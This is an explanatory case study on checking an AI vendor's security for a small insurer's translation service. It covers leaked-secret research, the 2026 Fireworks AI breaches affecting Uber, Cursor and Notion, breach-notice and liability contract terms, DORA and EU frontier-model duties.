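In 2025 Wiz searched GitHub for leaked secrets from 50 leading AI companies. It checked their current code, old versions, deleted copies and employees' personal repositories, and found verified secrets from 65% of the companies. One leaked token gave access to about a thousand private models. Nearly half of Wiz's attempts to report the leaks got no response.

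Wiz sells tools that find such problems, and the study counts exposed secrets rather than thefts. About two in three companies had exposed secrets, so a past leak does little to separate a careless vendor from a typical one. Unanswered reports are more worrying, because a company that doesn't read them leaves the exposed secret working.

Larkfield can use a free scanner to search its vendor's public repositories for exposed keys. It mustn't try any key it finds, since using somebody else's key may be a crime even if the owner published it by mistake. It should report any key it finds to the vendor and note how long the vendor takes to reply.

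To do that, Larkfield needs a contact address. Many companies publish one on their website in a file called `security.txt`. The file's expiry date shows whether anybody maintains it. A good vulnerability disclosure policy also promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith.

A vendor's channel for reporting security weaknesses can exist and still fail. PromptArmor (2026), a firm that monitors AI products, reported a weakness in the AI features of Notion, a workplace software company, on 24 December 2025. It submitted the report through HackerOne, a service that handles such reports, and the report was closed five days later as not applicable. PromptArmor published its findings on 7 January. Notion got in touch the same day and had a fix running by that night. This timeline is PromptArmor's own, but it suggests asking any vendor who decides that a report doesn't apply and whether the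 researcher can appeal.

### Fireworks AI's published assurance

Fireworks AI, which runs and fine-tunes open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers, had two break-ins in October 2026. It had already published nearly everything Larkfield asks its vendor for.

Fireworks AI listed a SOC 2 Type II report and three ISO certificates, for security, privacy and AI management. On its security page in June 2026, the company also promised least privilege for staff, logs of all access to customer data, real-time alerts on suspicious activity and careful vetting of subprocessors. It said it would not store prompts sent to open models unless the customer agreed. In *Fireworks Achieves Triple ISO Certification*, it told customers that the certificates would speed up their purchasing. The company's listing on Amazon's marketplace showed the same badges, but AWS noted there that a third party had taken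 them from the vendor's own trust centre, so the listing did not independently confirm them.

In the first break-in, the intruder used an employee's credentials, according to Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information*. Fireworks afterwards improved its logging and monitoring and removed "unnecessary elevated privileges", so some accounts had evidently held more access than the promise of least privilege implied. In the second, an intruder broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the intruder then moved from there to Fireworks' development machines, where customers' data was also at risk.

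The certificates may still have been accurate and the auditors careful, since an audit sample can miss the one account that matters. EY CertifyPoint warns on an ISO 27001 certificate it issued to Google that the certificate offers no assurance about the organisation's performance. Before the breach, Notion told its customers that it required its AI providers to meet standards equivalent to its own SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certificate, and Fireworks met that requirement on paper.

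### What Fireworks' customers learned, and when

The main dates come from Greig, ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach* and UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks notices that somebody is misusing internal credentials |
| 7 October | An intruder takes data about Uber's drivers |
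| 7–9 October | Fireworks tells customers it believes are affected, including Uber on the 9th, and publishes its first bulletin |
| 23–24 October | An intruder breaks into the outside cloud provider and reaches Fireworks' development machines |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion about unauthorised access. Notion's developers at first think it affected only synthetic test data |
| 6 November | Fireworks warns Notion that the intruder may have reached real customer data |
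| 8 November | Notion has a final list of what leaked |
| 9 November | Fireworks publishes a fuller account, and Notion starts telling its customers |

If both early dates are right, the intruder took Uber's data after Fireworks had noticed the misuse. Detection within a day is fast by most standards, but it helps only if the vendor can also revoke the credentials immediately.

Fireworks' early assurance about models and training data, which Infobae relayed, was too optimistic. By 9 November the company had found that the early October intrusion affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" at a limited number of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Incomplete models may include checkpoints from late in training, which can be almost as good as the finished model. A customer that relied on the first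 bulletin would have lost a month in which to respond.

Uber had given Fireworks access to a cloud storage area it had set up for the work. Uber's security team oversaw the area and had alerts switched on, but none went off because the intruder used Fireworks' valid credentials and its normal route to the data. An alert on the amount of data leaving the area might have caught the theft if Fireworks' normal use was steady. The intruder could not reach Uber's other systems from the storage area. UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers* says that Uber notified 149,346 people.

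Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had issued Fireworks a key to a read-only storage bucket. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that an attacker used the stolen key to reach records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025, a few of which contained passwords or keys. The attacker used these to get into Cursor's business software, found more credentials there, and on 29 October put a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. Up to 5,000 people installed it. CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*, which covers the first notice on 30 October, doesn't mention Fireworks. The connection became public about three weeks later, and *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reported it on 20 November.

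A hack of Fireworks AI exposed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's customer workspaces, according to *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026). Notion had used Fireworks to sort those chats into categories for a statistics feature. Most of the transcripts had no author's name or workspace number, but they contained whatever people had typed, including any passwords.

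Larkfield's outside tests wouldn't have predicted this breach. Even if Fireworks had revoked keys instantly and kept excellent usage records, the intruder would still have had an employee's login. But the customers could control what data they handed over. Cursor could have deleted the old sessions and searched the rest for credentials.

Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) adds that, by the company's own account, Fireworks found no effect on its inference product, the service that answers requests. If that is right, a customer that only sent requests was safer than one that had also left datasets there. Larkfield's translations only involve sending requests, while the fine-tuning offer would also involve leaving datasets with the vendor.

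### Contract terms in place of an audit

A contract can oblige the vendor to report problems and pay for some of the damage.

| Subject | Wording that leaves a gap | Wording to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Breach notice | Within 72 hours of confirming that an intruder accessed customer data | Within 24 hours of suspecting access to a system that holds our data, with updates until the list of affected files is final |
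| Retention | The vendor deletes prompts after 30 days | No copy remains anywhere after 65 days, including in backups |
| Fraudulent use | The customer pays for all use of its keys | The vendor pays for use after we revoke a key, and for use that follows a leak at the vendor |
| Exit | Either side may leave with 30 days' notice | The vendor gives 90 days' notice before closing the service, returns our data and confirms in writing that it has deleted its copies |
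| Checks | The vendor supplies its latest SOC 2 report | The vendor also answers written questions and accepts a shared audit after a serious breach |

When the breach-notice clock starts matters more than how many hours it runs. Suppose Notion's transcripts leaked in the intrusion of 24 October, and Fireworks had promised notice within 72 hours of confirming that customer data was involved. If Fireworks confirmed this on 8 November, it could have waited until 11 November, 18 days after the intrusion, and still kept its promise. If the clock starts at suspicion, notices arrive earlier, though some will be wrong or incomplete. Hugging Face published its July disclosure in the same week it detected the intrusion, while it was still working out whether customer data was affected. Larkfield can act on an early, incomplete notice like this by pausing the service and replacing its key.

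Liability clauses often limit the vendor's total payment to a year's fees. Larkfield pays $12 a day, or $4,380 a year. If intruders took the 19,500 letters the vendor might hold at any time, notifying the people concerned would cost $19,500 even at $1 per notice, before any legal claims. Larkfield should ask for a separate, higher limit for data breaches. Many standard terms offer much less. For instance, Fireworks' fees on Amazon's marketplace are non-refundable unless the law requires a refund.

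Exit terms matter even with a vendor that handles an incident well. Zeabur has announced that it will close because of its incident, according to Infobae, which cites Wiz. Notion was able to disconnect from Fireworks the morning after the first warning because it could switch off the statistics feature. Larkfield should rehearse disconnecting from its vendor once a year by sending a day's letters to a human translator.

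A customer that spends $4,380 a year has little power to change a large vendor's contract. It can still ask whether the vendor has standard terms for financial companies, which may already include most of this. If the vendor refuses even to name a deadline for breach notices, Larkfield should send it less data.

### DORA and shared audits

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required many of these terms since January 2025. It applies to banks, most insurers and other financial companies. Under Article 30, each of their contracts with technology suppliers must name the countries where the supplier processes data, provide for the return of the data if the supplier fails, and require the supplier to help when an incident affects the service.

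DORA requires more of a contract when the service supports a critical or important function. The contract must give the customer the right to inspect and audit the supplier, oblige the supplier to report developments that could affect the service, and set a transition period for leaving. If Larkfield is in the EU, it has to decide which of its services fall into this group. It could probably treat translation as less than critical, because a translation can wait a day or go to a person. That would be harder to argue for the model that suggests whether to pay a claim.

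The rules that accompany DORA allow customers to pool their inspections of a supplier, since few suppliers could cope with hundreds of separate ones. Several companies agree on the questions, hire one auditor, split the fee and receive the same report. Customers may also use certificates and the supplier's own audit reports, but for critical functions they can't rely on those alone indefinitely.

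If a shared audit cost $60,000 and 20 insurers split the cost equally, each would pay $3,000. That is two-thirds of what Larkfield spends on translations in a year, which is hard to justify for letters alone. The expense would be reasonable if the vendor held the archive of 20,000 letters and the weights trained on it. The insurers should choose the auditor themselves and include the systems that the vendor's SOC 2 report leaves out, since otherwise they would pay for evidence the report already provides.

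EU supervisors also examine some suppliers directly. Their first list of critical suppliers, in November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Customers can read the list, but not the supervisors' detailed findings.

### Legal duties on frontier developers

Laws on the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, create another kind of evidence. They can help Larkfield only if its vendor develops or resells access to such a model, and a small translation company may do neither.

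Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show how they comply with the AI Act. The code's security duties cover models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. A signatory has to state which attackers its security should stop, including insiders and outside criminals. It also has to keep track of where it stores unreleased weights, encrypt them, restrict access to them and test its defences.

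These duties mainly cover the developer's own weights. A developer could guard those weights well and still keep customers' prompts in a poorly protected log. Larkfield should therefore treat a signature as evidence that the developer takes theft seriously, and ask separately how it protects Larkfield's letters.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for these developers on 2 August 2026, and that month it sent requests for information, which don't imply wrongdoing. A developer can be fined for giving the Commission incorrect information, so its answers deserve more trust than its answers to a customer questionnaire. However, customers don't receive the answers sent to the Commission. Illinois will add audits of frontier developers from 2028.

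| Evidence | Who gets the details | What a customer can see |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The Commission's AI Office | Whether the developer signed, and any summary it publishes with sensitive details removed |
| The Commission's requests for information | The Commission | The answers only if the Commission or the developer publishes them |
| Illinois audits | The auditor and the developer first | Nothing before 2028. After that, whatever the law or the developer makes public |

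When the first Illinois audits appear, Larkfield should read them as it would a SOC 2 report and check whether they cover the systems that store customers' data.

### Larkfield's decision

Larkfield will keep the translation service, with less data and a capped key, and decline the fine-tuning offer.

To send less data, the application replaces names, addresses, policy numbers and bank details with placeholders such as PERSON_1 before a letter leaves Larkfield. It keeps the real values and puts them back into the translation. Somebody should first check the results on 200 old letters. Even if they find no missed details, the application could still miss some in up to 1.5% of letters, or four or five a day. Placeholders also can't disguise an unusual story, such as an accident that made the local news, so letters with medical reports go to a human translator.

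Declining the whole service would be safer for the data, but the vendor's known faults don't justify it yet. Three accounts stayed open too long, and an auditor accepted an unchecked answer about stored prompts. If Larkfield switched vendors, it would have to start its checks again, and the new vendor could easily have the same problems.

Hosting an open-weight translation model is a closer choice. If a suitable accelerator rents for $2 an hour and Larkfield runs it ten hours a day on 250 working days, hosting costs $5,000 a year, compared with $4,380 for the vendor. The letters would stay in Larkfield's own cloud account. But Larkfield would have to maintain another server and check the quality of the translations, and a mistake in a claims letter can cost more than either bill.

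| New evidence | What Larkfield would do |
|---|---|
| An open-weight model translates 200 test letters as well as the vendor's does, and an engineer has time to maintain it | Host the model itself |
| The next SOC 2 report covers fine-tuning with real tests, Larkfield can hold the master key, and the vendor agrees to 24-hour breach notice | Accept the fine-tuning offer, with personal details removed from the archive |
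| The vendor passes letters to a company missing from its subprocessor list | Stop sending letters until it explains why |
| A revoked key still works after an hour and the vendor won't fix it | Decline, and move the letters to another vendor or human translators |
| A Larkfield key opens another customer's files, or the vendor conceals a breach | Decline immediately |

The security officer is still waiting for the login records of the three leavers and proof that the vendor deletes old prompts. She gives the vendor until 31 January 2027. If the records show that one of the three logged in after leaving, or if nothing arrives by then, Larkfield will revoke both keys and send the letters to human translators.
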